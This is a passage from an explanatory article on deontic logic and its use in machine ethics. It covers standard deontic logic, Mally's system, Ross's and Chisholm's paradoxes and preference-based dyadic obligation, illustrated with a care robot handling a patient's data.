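# Deontic logic and the formal representation of obligations in machine ethics

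## What deontic logic is and why machines are given one

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. One such question is whether a nurse who must record every dose is therefore permitted to record a particular dose. The name comes from the Greek for "that which is binding". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, it seems to have entered English when C. D. Broad suggested it to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 work founded the modern subject.

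Machine ethics is the study of how an autonomous system, such as a care robot or a driverless car, can take account of moral and legal norms in its decisions. Researchers in the field turned to deontic logic because a formula has a fixed meaning and software can work out what follows from it. A person can also read the formula afterwards and see which norm led to which verdict. The norms must first be formalised, which means translating them from ordinary language into formulas or formal rules. Much of the dispute in the field is about what that translation should look like.

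### The operators and the square

An operator, in this context, is an expression that turns one sentence into another, as "it is not the case that" does. Deontic logic has three main ones. Where A is any sentence, OA means "it is obligatory that A", PA means "it is permitted that A" and FA means "it is forbidden that A". Logicians usually take O as basic and define the other two from it, with the sign ¬ for "not":

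- PA means ¬O¬A: A is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
- FA means O¬A: A is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

One can also start from permission and define OA as ¬P¬A, so that an act is obligatory when omitting it is not permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century and describes it as quite explicit in Leibniz. An act that is neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional, but it need not be morally indifferent. If you borrow a friend's car, buying your friend dinner when you return it is optional, but it is still a kindness.

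Four formulas, OA, FA, PA and P¬A (it is permitted that not A), form the corners of what logicians call the deontic square. The square consists of these relations:

| Formulas | Relation |
|---|---|
| OA and FA | They cannot both be true. |
| PA and P¬A | They cannot both be false. |
| OA and P¬A; FA and PA | In each pair, exactly one is true. |
| OA and PA; FA and P¬A | In each pair, the first entails the second. |

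Only the third row is a matter of definition. Each of the others amounts to the same substantive principle, ¬(OA & O¬A), which rules out that a thing and its opposite are both obligatory. Someone who has promised one friend to come to a meeting and another friend to stay away from it may well think that both promises bind, and would then have to give up most of the square.

### Possible worlds and what follows from what

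Logicians use possible worlds to explain when such formulas are true. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and every sentence is either true or false at each world. For example, a robot might erase a file at noon in one world and keep it in another.

A conclusion follows logically from some premises, or the premises entail it, when the conclusion is true in every world where all the premises are true. "The robot erased the file and sent a report" entails "the robot erased the file". The second sentence does not entail the first, because in some worlds the robot erased the file but sent no report.

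Standard deontic logic, the benchmark against which logicians measure other systems, interprets obligation in terms of acceptable worlds. A world is acceptable relative to a given world if everything obligatory in the given world happens in it. In the given world, A is obligatory (OA) when it holds in all the acceptable worlds, permitted (PA) when it holds in at least one of them, and forbidden (FA) when it holds in none.

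Deontic logic comes from the logic of necessity, where "necessarily A" is true when A holds in every world that counts as possible. Scholars in the Islamic world were comparing obligation with necessity by the tenth century, and European scholars had begun to do so before the fourteenth. But whatever is necessary is also true, whereas people and machines often fail to do what they ought. The actual world therefore need not be among the acceptable worlds, where every obligation is met, and a logic in which OA ("A is obligatory") entails A cannot represent a violated obligation.

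### Mally, Menger and von Wright

The first formal system of deontic logic had exactly this defect. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published it in 1926. He had noticed in 1919 that everybody was using the word "self-determination", tried to get clear about what it meant, and concluded that the concept he needed to capture in axioms was "ought". To ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if", he added five laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally’s Deontic Logic* sets out and analyses. Three of them matter most here (Mally wrote an exclamation mark where modern authors write O, and "A requires B" is his phrase for "if A, then B ought to be the case"):

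- If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C.
- There is something, U, that is unconditionally obligatory.
- U does not require its own negation.

The first law causes trouble because Mally read "implies" as material implication, on which "if B then C" is true whenever B is false or C is true, whether or not B has anything to do with C. The law therefore makes C obligatory whenever B is obligatory and "if B then C" is true, even if the connection between them is accidental. For example, if John ought to go to prison for stealing, and he is so ill that he will in fact die if he goes there, it follows from the first law that he ought to die.

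In 1939 Karl Menger proved that in Mally's system A is obligatory if and only if A is the case. The short proof below differs from Menger's own.

Suppose first that A is true. Then "if U then A" is true because A is. Since U is obligatory, A is also obligatory by the first law.

Suppose A is obligatory but false. Because A is false, "if A then not-U" is true. By the first law, not-U is then obligatory, including on the condition U. So U requires its own negation, which Mally's last law excludes, and therefore A cannot be false.

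Menger concluded that one can insert or delete the sign for "ought" anywhere in a formula without changing anything. Mally had come close to seeing this himself. He said that some of his theorems seemed to equate being obligatory with being the case, and he called them his most surprising results, but he defended them as truths about "correct willing". Almost all later logicians have sided with Menger.

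Two small changes repair the system. One restricts the first law to cases in which the implication from B to C is provable rather than merely true. The other drops Mally's law equating "if A, then B ought to be the case" with "it ought to be the case that if A then B". The result is equivalent to standard deontic logic, provided U is read as a trivial truth. But nobody made these changes at the time, and deontic logic made little progress for more than a decade after Menger's criticism.

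Von Wright restarted deontic logic in 1951. He modeled it on the logic of necessity and possibility, which Mally had not been able to draw on. He applied his operators to types of act, such as theft or keeping a promise, rather than to whole sentences as Mally had. Later logicians went back to sentences, and von Wright did the same in the 1960s.

### Can norms follow from one another at all?

Even a system without Mally's defect faces an objection of principle, known as Jørgensen's dilemma. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised it in the late 1930s, and Hilpinen (2006) reconstructs it in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*. Entailment, as defined above, is a relation between sentences that can be true or false. "Close the door!" is neither true nor false, and the same seems to hold of norms in general. If so, no norm can be the premise or conclusion of a logical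 inference. Yet some inferences among norms look as compelling as any others, such as Jørgensen's own example: love your neighbour as yourself; love yourself; therefore, love your neighbour.

One early response, proposed by Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey in 1939, was to define valid inference in terms of satisfaction instead of truth. On their account, a command is never true, but it is satisfied when what it commands is the case.

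The usual reply distinguishes a norm from the statement that a norm is in force. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives an example. A person in authority who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" creates a permission, while a passer-by who says the same words reports one, and the report is true or false depending on the local regulations. Deontic logic can then take such reports as its subject matter and keep the ordinary definition of entailment.

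This suits machines rather well, because a robot does not make its own rules. The formulas in its memory describe what a legislature, an employer or a patient has laid down, and that description can be correct or mistaken.

Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two Argentine philosophers of law, nevertheless regarded the reply as a serious logical mistake if it is meant to yield a logic of norms. A legislator can issue two incompatible norms. A truthful report of that legal system must then contain both "A is obligatory in this system" and "not-A is obligatory in this system", so the principle behind the deontic square fails for reports even if it holds for norms. Hilpinen disagrees that norms and reports need separate logics. On his account, the person in authority and the passer-by express the same proposition; the first makes it true by uttering it in the right circumstances, and the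 second relies on its already being true. That may well be the better account of what norms are, but it does not help a programmer who has faithfully encoded two regulations and finds that they clash. The possibility of such clashes is one reason some of the systems developed since von Wright abandon the square.

### What machines use formal norms for

*Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for building and testing systems that reason about norms, and describes a representative architecture. One component plans and proposes actions. A separate ethical reasoner receives each proposal, the relevant facts and a set of formalised norms, then judges whether the action is acceptable and explains why. The machine holds back at least its most critical actions until the reasoner has judged them. The planner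 can be a neural network or a set of hand-written rules, because the reasoner checks the proposed action whichever way the planner arrived at it.

Formal norms can serve three purposes in work of this kind.

Before a machine uses a set of norms, engineers can check whether the norms are consistent, whether a particular obligation follows from them, and whether a described situation complies with them. A theorem prover, which is software that searches for or checks formal proofs, can establish that a conclusion follows from the norms. A model finder can show that the norms are consistent by finding a possible situation in which all the formulas representing them are true together.

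A machine that reasons with norms at run time draws its own conclusions about circumstances that nobody listed in advance. Benzmüller and colleagues give the example of a smart home that processes personal data around the clock and should be able to check whether it complies with data-protection law and act if it finds a breach. An ethical governor is a component that goes further by blocking or changing proposed actions that violate the norms.

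**Proving properties of the machine.** The norm is a specification, and the aim is to prove that the system, or a mathematical model of it, never violates the norm. The machine need not represent the norm itself. For example, it may be possible to prove that a simple controller never transmits a patient's record, even if the controller does not represent privacy.

These purposes are easy to confuse. Showing that a set of norms is consistent, for example, is no evidence that a particular robot will obey them.

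### A running example

The formal systems differ most visibly when one applies them to the same case. The following one adapts a data-protection problem from Benzmüller and colleagues. A care robot keeps data about a patient, and its situation is this:

1. The robot ought to process the patient's data lawfully.
2. If it processes the data lawfully, it ought not to erase them.
3. If it does not process the data lawfully, it ought to erase them.
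4. It has processed the data unlawfully.
5. If a legal claim depends on the data, it ought not to erase them.

In the original case, (1) and (3) come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, (2) reflects the sort of agreement a company makes with a customer, and (4) is a plain fact. The robot and (5) are additions.

Let L stand for "the robot processes the data lawfully", E for "the robot erases the data" and C for "a legal claim depends on the data". Most readers will find the first four sentences consistent. They include a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when another obligation has been violated. Here, the duty to erase the data arises only because the robot has violated its duty to process them lawfully. The list leaves open whether C is true. If it is, (3) and (5) conflict, and something has to determine which prevails.

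Sentence (1) becomes OL and (4) becomes ¬L. The others are conditional, and each can be written in two ways with the notation introduced so far. Sentence (2), for example, could be L → O¬E, "if the robot processes the data lawfully, then it is obligatory that it does not erase them", or O(L → ¬E), "it is obligatory that, if the robot processes the data lawfully, it does not erase them". Mally treated the two forms as equivalent, but they are not. Given (4), L is false, so on the material reading of "if" the first formula is true whatever the robot's duties are. The second depends on what happens in the acceptable worlds, which the robot's misconduct in the actual world does not settle.

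## Obligation as what holds in every ideal world

Standard deontic logic (SDL) rests on the idea that an obligation is whatever holds in every acceptable world. Many authors call these worlds ideal. Logicians also call the system KD, after its two characteristic axioms.

### The system

The language of SDL consists of sentence letters such as L and E, the connectives ¬, &, ∨ ("or", which allows both) and →, and the operator O, which attaches to one sentence at a time. PA and FA abbreviate ¬O¬A and O¬A. Every tautology is an axiom, a tautology being a formula that its connectives alone make true, such as L ∨ ¬L. Two further axioms govern obligation:

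- K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, then its "then" part is obligatory too.
- D: OA → ¬O¬A. This is the principle behind the deontic square.

The logic has two rules of inference. Modus ponens lets us derive B from A and A → B. Necessitation lets us derive OA from A if A is a theorem, meaning a formula provable from the axioms alone. The care robot ought to process the patient's data lawfully (OL). If O(L → ¬E) correctly represents its duty not to erase lawfully processed data, then it follows by K that the robot ought not to erase the data (O¬E).

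Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory. Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, objects that a person who must pay their debts would also be obliged to either commit mass murder or not commit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone defends the rule as a truth about obligation. Logicians keep it because it places SDL in a well-understood family of modal logics. *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality* gives SDL a semantics without possible worlds, then sketches an amended version in which the rule fails.

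In the usual semantics, a model consists of a set of worlds, an assignment of truth values to the sentence letters at each world, and a relation that links each world to the worlds that are ideal relative to it. OA is true at a world when A is true at every world ideal relative to it. The only condition on the relation is that it must be serial, meaning that every world has at least one world that is ideal relative to it.

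Which worlds are ideal depends on the world in question, because norms can differ between worlds. The textbook *Logic 2* gives the example of a world whose traffic law requires cyclists to wear top hats. A cyclist there without a top hat breaks that world's law but not ours. One could instead judge all worlds by a single set of norms, which gives a stronger logic, KD45. But the two logics differ only on formulas that nest one deontic operator inside another, such as OPA.

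The following model has three worlds. S stands for "the robot sends the patient a summary of the data". World 1 is the actual world, where the robot has processed the data unlawfully.

| World | L | E | S | Worlds ideal relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | false | false | false | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | true | false | true | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | true | false | false | 2 and 3 |

OL is true at world 1 because L is true at both ideal worlds, 2 and 3. L is false at world 1 itself, so the robot has violated the obligation, but the obligation still holds. O¬E is also true at world 1, so erasing the data is forbidden. Sending the summary is optional because S is true at one ideal world and false at the other.

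The model also fails to capture the robot's duty to erase data that it has processed unlawfully, because no ideal world contains any such data. O(¬L → E) and O(¬L → ¬E) are therefore both true at world 1, so neither gives the robot any guidance. Logics of conditional obligation grew out of a paradox about duties of this kind, which Roderick Chisholm published in 1963.

### The case for SDL

Unlike Mally's system, SDL keeps "is" and "ought" apart. An obligation can go unfulfilled, as with the violated duty OL, and what is the case need not be obligatory. At world 1, for example, the robot sends no summary, yet O¬S is false.

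Obligation implies permission because of seriality, the condition that every world has at least one world that is ideal relative to it. Suppose OA is true at some world. A is then true in every world that is ideal relative to it, and since there is at least one, A is permitted. If there were none, OA would be true for every A, because there would be no ideal world in which A failed, and PA would be false for every A. A drawback of seriality is that contradictory promises cannot both bind, and logics with overridable rules exist largely to avoid that result.

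SDL has three technical properties that matter most to a programmer. It is sound, meaning that every theorem is true at every world of every model, and complete, meaning that every formula true at every world of every model is a theorem. Every formula therefore has either a proof or a counterexample, but not both. SDL is also decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula is a theorem. This is possible because any formula that is not a theorem is false somewhere in a finite model, and the formula's length limits how large that model needs to be.

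### Obligation as a kind of necessity

In the 1950s Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found a way to define obligation in terms of ordinary necessity, an idea that goes back to Leibniz. Write □A for "necessarily A" and ◇A for "possibly A", and let d be a special sentence meaning "all normative demands are met". Kanger's definitions are:

- OA means □(d → A): meeting all demands necessitates A.
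- PA means ◇(d & A): A is compatible with meeting all demands.
- FA means □(A → ¬d): A makes it impossible to meet all demands.

The logic needs K and the necessitation rule for □, and one new axiom, ◇d, which means that it is possible to meet all the demands. D then follows, because if OA and O¬A were both true, d would necessitate both A and ¬A and so would be impossible, contrary to the axiom. The principle that "ought" implies "can", which SDL cannot express, also follows, because if d is possible and necessitates A, then A is possible.

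Anderson used the opposite constant, s, for "there is a liability to sanction", and defined OA as □(¬A → s). This definition has practical appeal because it expresses obligation in terms of what raises a violation flag, and software for ordinary modal logic can handle it.

It is doubtful whether either definition explains what an obligation is. "All normative demands are met" seems to mean that all obligations are fulfilled, which would make Kanger's definition circular. Anderson's is less obviously circular, but it seems that people can neglect some duties, such as a general duty of charity, without anyone having a right to punish them. The definitions also yield a slightly stronger logic than SDL. If whatever is necessary is true, as one would expect, then O(OA → A) is a theorem, meaning that it ought to be that whatever ought to be is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes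 that, on the most plausible version of the reduction, SDL is too weak.

### Closure under consequence and its paradoxes

SDL is more often criticized for being too strong. Most of the problems come from closure under consequence, which can be derived in four lines: if A is obligatory and A entails B, then B is obligatory.

1. A → B is a theorem (assumption).
2. O(A → B), from 1 by necessitation.
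3. O(A → B) → (OA → OB), which is axiom K.
4. OA → OB, from 2 and 3 by modus ponens.

This also follows from the semantics, because if A holds in every ideal world, and B holds wherever A does, then B holds in every ideal world.

Closure is often desirable. If a robot ought to encrypt a file and send it, then presumably it ought to encrypt the file. But closure also produces several well-known paradoxes. According to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), researchers use these paradoxes as sanity checks for existing systems and as a reason to build new ones.

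The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published the best known of them in 1941. Let M stand for "the letter is posted" and B for "the letter is burned".

1. OM (premise).
2. M → (M ∨ B), a tautology.
3. OM → O(M ∨ B), from 2 by closure.
4. O(M ∨ B), from 1 and 3.

So anyone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. That sounds like an obligation one could fulfil by burning the letter.

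Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox, from 1958, concerns a conjunction. Smith has been robbed (R), and Jones ought to help him (H).

1. O(H & R): it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed (premise).
2. (H & R) → R, a tautology.
3. O(H & R) → OR, from 2 by closure.
4. OR, from 1 and 3.

So it ought to be that Smith has been robbed. One natural response is that the robbery does not belong inside the obligation, so the first line should be R & OH. But OR still follows if H means that Jones helps a victim of robbery, because H then entails R by itself.

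*Logic 2* points out that in an ideal world nobody has been robbed and there is no victim to help, so on the simple semantics Jones has no duty to help in the first place. To fix this, the textbook ranks worlds from better to worse and considers only those compatible with the circumstances. Smith has been robbed in all of them, and in the best of them Jones helps him. This restores Jones's duty, but OR is still true, because R holds in every world under consideration. On this account, anything that can no longer be changed is obligatory, so a robot that has leaked a medical record would be correct to report that the leak ought to have happened.

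Lennart Åqvist's variant of the Good Samaritan paradox is a problem for any system that monitors others. Only truths can be known, so "the police officer knows that Smith robbed Jones" entails that Smith robbed Jones. If the officer ought to know this, closure under entailment makes the robbery obligatory. Likewise, if an auditing program ought to know about every data breach that occurs, those breaches would be obligatory.

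### Free choice

Ross's 1941 paper is also the source of a puzzle about permission. A host who tells a guest "you may sleep on the sofa-bed or in the guest room" seems to permit each. In SDL, however, P(A ∨ B) entails neither PA nor PB. It requires only that A ∨ B be true in some ideal world, and a world where only A is true is enough. Suppose a robot may send a patient's record to the doctor but not to an insurer. The formula for "it may send the record to the doctor or to an insurer" is then true, but a robot that took it as permission to do either could break the rules by sending the record to an insurer.

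One might simply add the missing inference as an axiom: P(A ∨ B) → (PA & PB). The result is a disaster.

1. ¬(A ∨ B) → ¬A, a tautology.
2. O¬(A ∨ B) → O¬A, from 1 by closure.
3. PA → P(A ∨ B), from 2 by reversing the conditional and using the definition of P.
4. P(A ∨ B) → PB, from the new axiom.
5. PA → PB, from 3 and 4.

Since B can be any sentence, everything is permitted if anything is. It also follows that nothing is obligatory. If OA were true, PA would follow by D, then P¬A by line 5, and P¬A contradicts OA.

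Line 2 again relies on closure, so a logic with closure cannot accept unrestricted free choice without a similar collapse. Some philosophers distinguish two senses of "permitted". Others hold that the free choice does not follow from the permission itself, and that the guest infers it from the host's choice of words. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports no clear consensus on a treatment. An engineer who knows that a regulation offers a real choice can write PA & PB from the start, but the engineer has to recognize which kind of "or" the regulation contains.

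### Are the odd conclusions harmless?

Defenders of SDL accept O(M ∨ B) and try to explain why it sounds wrong. "I posted the letter" entails "I posted the letter or burned it", but someone who knows the first and says only the second misleads listeners, who expect a speaker to be as informative as the occasion requires. Similarly, telling someone that they ought to post a letter or burn it suggests that either will do, but the sentence doesn't mean that. The original duty, OM, also remains in force, and burning the letter violates it.

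*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) goes further and denies that there is a paradox. In answer set programming (ASP), a programmer writes a problem as a set of rules and software computes the solutions. The paper argues that posting or burning counts as a way of mailing the letter only because posting does, and that a programmer would have no basis for adding a rule that leads from mailing to burning. This is true but irrelevant, because SDL derives O(M ∨ B) from OM without any such rule.

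How well the defenders' reply works for a machine depends on how the machine uses the obligations it derives. If a robot accepts only plans that meet every obligation on its list, O(M ∨ B) is harmless, because any plan on which the robot posts the letter also makes M ∨ B true. In general, a plan that fulfils the original norms also fulfils whatever follows from them.

The reply fails if one component of a system passes only a derived obligation to another. A planner instructed only to make M ∨ B true with the least effort will burn the letter whenever the fireplace is nearer than the postbox. The same problem arises with conjunctions. If a robot ought to disconnect a feeding tube and connect a clean one, then by closure it ought to disconnect the tube, and a planner given only that obligation could disconnect the tube without connecting the clean one.

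The reply also fails if the robot cannot meet all its obligations and chooses the plan that violates the fewest. *A semantics for obligations* (2008) gives a sharper version of Ross's example, with two independent duties, to post the letter and to water the plants (W). From OM it follows that one ought to post the letter or not water the plants. Suppose that the post office has closed, so that M is false whatever the robot does:

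| Obligation | The robot waters the plants | The robot does not |
|---|---|---|
| OM | violated | violated |
| OW | met | violated |
| O(M ∨ ¬W), derived from OM | violated | met |

If only the two original duties count, watering the plants is better, with one violation against two for leaving them dry. If the derived obligation also counts, the plans tie at two violations each. O(M ∨ ¬W ∨ B) also follows from OM, and if it is added and the robot does not burn the letter, watering the plants has three violations and leaving them dry has two. Leaving them dry violates other consequences, such as O(M ∨ W), that watering satisfies. The robot's choice would depend on which consequences its theorem prover happened to derive.

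The remedy is to count violations only of the norms that somebody laid down. SDL has no notation for marking these norms, since OM and O(M ∨ B) are formulas of the same kind. The designer therefore has to list them separately.

### Weakening the logic

Revisers prefer to block the inferences. Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic, from 1980, replaces the set of ideal worlds with neighbourhood semantics, in which each world has a collection of sets of worlds, called its neighbourhoods. OA is true at a world when the set of all worlds where A is true is one of that world's neighbourhoods. One can think of each neighbourhood as one demand, represented by the worlds that satisfy it.

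Chellas requires that the empty set never be a neighbourhood, so nothing impossible is obligatory. He also requires that every superset of a neighbourhood be a neighbourhood.

In SDL, OA and OB together entail O(A & B), because if A and B each hold in every ideal world, so does A & B. This inference fails in Chellas's logic, because two sets of worlds can be neighbourhoods without their overlap being one. OA and O¬A can therefore both be true, so a machine can represent two conflicting norms without contradiction. Necessitation also fails, because a world may have no neighbourhoods, and nothing is obligatory at such a world.

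Obligation is still closed under consequence, however. Every world where the letter is posted is a world where it is posted or burned, so by the second condition, OM still implies O(M ∨ B). The Good Samaritan argument remains valid for the same reason.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) keeps a fragment of Chellas's logic and restricts the language. O and F may apply to a sentence letter, or to another obligation or prohibition, but not to a compound such as M ∨ B or H & R, so Ross's conclusion is not a formula. The restriction comes partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit philosophical school which held that each command has a single goal. Reasoning in the fragment reduces to ordinary propositional logic. The machine gives each norm a weight and chooses the decision with the least total violation. Because of the restriction, derived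 disjunctions cannot distort this total as they did in the plants example.

The drawback is that some legitimate obligations cannot be expressed. *A semantics for obligations* gives the example of the duty, at the scene of an accident, to call an ambulance or give first aid. Two separate obligations would require the bystander to do both, and a single new letter for "calls an ambulance or gives first aid" would leave the machine without the information that either act is enough.

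A less drastic option is to keep the full language and weaken closure. Sven Danielsson argued that a restricted version of the closure rule solves Ross's paradox, but Jörg Hansen replies in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that it does not.

### Giving up ideal worlds

Hansson thinks that repairs of this sort don't remove the source of the problem. If obligations are whatever holds throughout some set of worlds, closure follows no matter which worlds are in the set, so it doesn't help to choose the ideal worlds more carefully or to rank worlds and take the best. His example is a duty to take a boat without its owner's consent and use it to rescue a drowning person. Closure yields a duty to take the boat without consent, but there is no such duty in isolation. *Arguing from facts to duties and conversely* (2002) also rejects closure, but starts from the claim that many obligations exist only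 because the world is as it is, and so have nothing to do with what happens in ideal worlds.

Hansson proposes to base obligation on a comparison of omissions. If A is obligatory, and omitting B is at least as bad as omitting A, then B is obligatory. For example, if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, you ought not to be drunk. In terms of permission, the principle is that whatever is at least as good as something permitted is also permitted. Hansson compares omissions because an act can be better than an obligatory one without being obligatory. Returning a borrowed car washed and with a full tank is better than merely returning it, but only returning it is obligatory.

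Ross's inference from OM to O(M ∨ B) now needs the extra premise that leaving the letter both unposted and unburned is at least as bad as not posting it. But a letter that is neither posted nor burned can still be posted tomorrow, whereas one that is simply not posted may have been burned. Anyone who therefore considers not posting it worse can accept OM and reject O(M ∨ B).

Hansson assumes that preferences rank all actions consistently, and proves that closure then holds for every notion of obligation of this kind only if a less specific act is always at least as good as a more specific one. The washed car example violates this condition.

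It is hard to say where the comparison of actions comes from. Hansson tries to derive it from a ranking of complete alternatives, using the best and worst alternatives in which each action occurs. If only the worst counts, contradictions become obligatory, and one must be indifferent between a worthless piece of paper and a ticket in a two-ticket lottery with a prize of a million. If only the best counts, closure returns. Three of the mixed methods he considers avoid these results, but he concedes that the principles characterising them are too complex to be satisfactory, and that no one has yet found a semantics as simple as SDL's that avoids SDL's implausible consequences.

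Another drawback is that no plausible preference relation guarantees axiom D for every obligation predicate of this kind. The step from "obligatory" to "permitted", which can be derived in two lines in SDL, would therefore need a separate justification. The later *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) also derives obligation from preference but starts from a different logic of preference.

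## Obligation as conditional on circumstances

Sven Ove Hansson's proposal compares individual actions, while an older family of logics compares whole worlds. The main purpose of these older logics is to represent contrary-to-duty obligations, which SDL cannot express properly.

### Chisholm's paradox

In Roderick Chisholm's 1963 example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. Sentences (1) to (4) about the care robot have the same structure. Lawful processing of the data (L) replaces going to help, and erasing the data (E) replaces not telling the neighbours.

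The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The translation closest to Chisholm's wording makes them inconsistent in SDL:

1. OL
2. O(L → ¬E)
3. ¬L → OE
4. ¬L
5. O¬E, from 1 and 2 by axiom K.
6. OE, from 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
7. ¬OE, from 5 by axiom D, which contradicts 6.

A contradiction entails every statement. When Benzmüller and colleagues gave a theorem prover their original version of the example, it derived an obligation to kill Mary, although none of the norms mention her.

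One can also translate both conditionals in the same way, or swap the two forms. The contradiction then disappears, but so does the independence of the sentences:

| Sentence (2) | Sentence (3) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(L → ¬E) | ¬L → OE | The sentences are inconsistent. |
| O(L → ¬E) | O(¬L → E) | (3) follows from (1). |
| L → O¬E | ¬L → OE | (2) follows from (4). |
| L → O¬E | O(¬L → E) | (3) follows from (1), and (2) from (4). |

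The formula O(¬L → E) follows from OL because ¬L → E is true wherever L is, and obligation is closed under logical consequence. The formula L → O¬E follows from ¬L because a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false.

The third row at least yields the right instruction, OE. But OL and OE together entail O(L & E), so the robot ought to process the data lawfully and erase them, which (2) was meant to exclude. Logicians call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of someone who ought both to keep a promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

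Giving up axiom D does not help much either. Lines 5 and 6 still follow, so the robot ought to erase the data and ought not to, although the original sentences describe no such conflict. If K and necessitation remain, a single conflict also makes everything obligatory, because it leaves no ideal worlds.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians almost universally accept Chisholm's conclusion that a one-place obligation operator O and a material conditional cannot express a contrary-to-duty obligation. They still disagree about whether expressing one requires a special two-place operator or only a better conditional.

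### The gentle murder

James Forrester showed in 1984 that a single conditional obligation is enough to produce a paradox. Let M now stand for "Smith murders Jones" and G for "Smith murders Jones gently".

1. O¬M: Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. M → OG: if he does murder him, he ought to do it gently.
3. M: he does murder him.
4. OG, from 2 and 3 by modus ponens.
5. OM, from 4 by closure, because G entails M.

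Line 5 contradicts line 1 by axiom D. A care robot could face the same problem if it must not disclose a patient's record but, if it does disclose the record, must do so in encrypted form. Disclosing the record in encrypted form is still disclosing it, so a robot that disclosed the record would derive a duty to disclose it.

van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, describe several ways out. Lou Goble blames closure and rejects it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reads line 2 as saying that there is an event which is a murder, and that this event ought to be gentle. The obligation then applies only to the gentleness, and nothing follows about a duty to murder. Neither diagnosis fits Chisholm's paradox. The contradiction there comes from K without any use of closure, and erasing data does not entail having processed them unlawfully.

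### Ranking the worlds

SDL sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but some unacceptable worlds are worse than others, and a contrary-to-duty obligation requires us to avoid the worse ones. Bengt Hansson (not the Hansson of the previous section) therefore proposed ranking the worlds in 1969. Goble, in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic*, also counts Sven Danielsson, Bas van Fraassen and David Lewis among the pioneers of this approach. Lennart Åqvist later developed it into the systems that logicians now most often use as reference points.

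A model differs from one for SDL only in its relation between worlds, which is now "at least as good as". The new operator, O(B/A), reads "given A, B is obligatory". It takes two sentences at once and does not abbreviate any combination of O and →. If we call a world where A is true an A-world, the truth conditions are:

- O(B/A) is true when all the best A-worlds are B-worlds.
- P(B/A), "given A, B is permitted", is true when at least one of the best A-worlds is a B-world.
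- OB, without a condition, is true when B holds in all the best worlds overall.

The four sentences about the robot become OL, O(¬E/L), O(E/¬L) and ¬L. L and E can combine in four ways, which we can rank from best to worst:

| World | L | E | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | true | false | processes lawfully, keeps the data |
| 2 | true | true | processes lawfully, erases the data |
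| 3 | false | true | processes unlawfully, erases the data |
| 4 (worst, actual) | false | false | processes unlawfully, keeps the data |

The best world overall is 1, where L is true, so OL is true. The best L-world is also 1, where E is false, so O(¬E/L) is true. The best ¬L-world is 3, where E is true, so O(E/¬L) is true. The robot is actually in world 4, so ¬L is true as well. All four sentences are true together, so they are consistent.

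The norms are also independent of one another. Swapping worlds 1 and 2 in the ranking makes only (2) false, swapping 3 and 4 makes only (3) false, and moving 3 and 4 above 1 and 2 makes only (1) false. If the robot is in world 1, sentence (4) is false and the norms still hold.

Forrester's paradox has a similar solution. Worlds without a murder are best, those with a gentle murder come next, and those with a violent one are worst. O¬M and O(G/M) are both true, and closure leads from O(G/M) only to O(M/M), which is trivially true because all the best murder-worlds are murder-worlds. The theorem still sounds awkward, since it makes every A obligatory given A.

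The ranking contains more information than the norms do. The norms in the regulation and the customer agreement require world 2 to be worse than world 1, but they don't determine whether it is better or worse than world 3. If a designer ranks world 2 below world 3, then O(¬L/E) is true, which means that, given that the robot erases the data, it ought to have processed them unlawfully. If the designer ranks world 2 above world 3, O(L/E) is true instead. The designer may make this choice without noticing.

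The same is true of the clash between (3) and (5), the duty to keep data on which a legal claim depends (C). O(E/¬L) and O(¬E/C) are consistent, because the best ¬L-worlds may be ones without a legal claim and the best C-worlds may be ones with lawful processing. In worlds where both ¬L and C are true, the robot's obligation depends on how the model ranks those worlds.

### Ties, gaps and missing best worlds

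So far there has been exactly one best world for each condition. When there isn't, the meaning of "best" matters. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) distinguishes two meanings. An A-world is optimal if it is at least as good as every A-world, and maximal if no A-world is strictly better. The two coincide if all worlds are comparable, but otherwise a world can be maximal without being optimal.

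Suppose the robot has processed the data unlawfully, so that only worlds 3 and 4 matter:

| How the worlds compare | If "best" means optimal | If "best" means maximal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 is better than 4 | The robot ought to erase the data. | The same. |
| 3 and 4 are equally good | Either course is permitted. | The same. |
| 3 and 4 are incomparable | Everything is obligatory. | Either course is permitted. |

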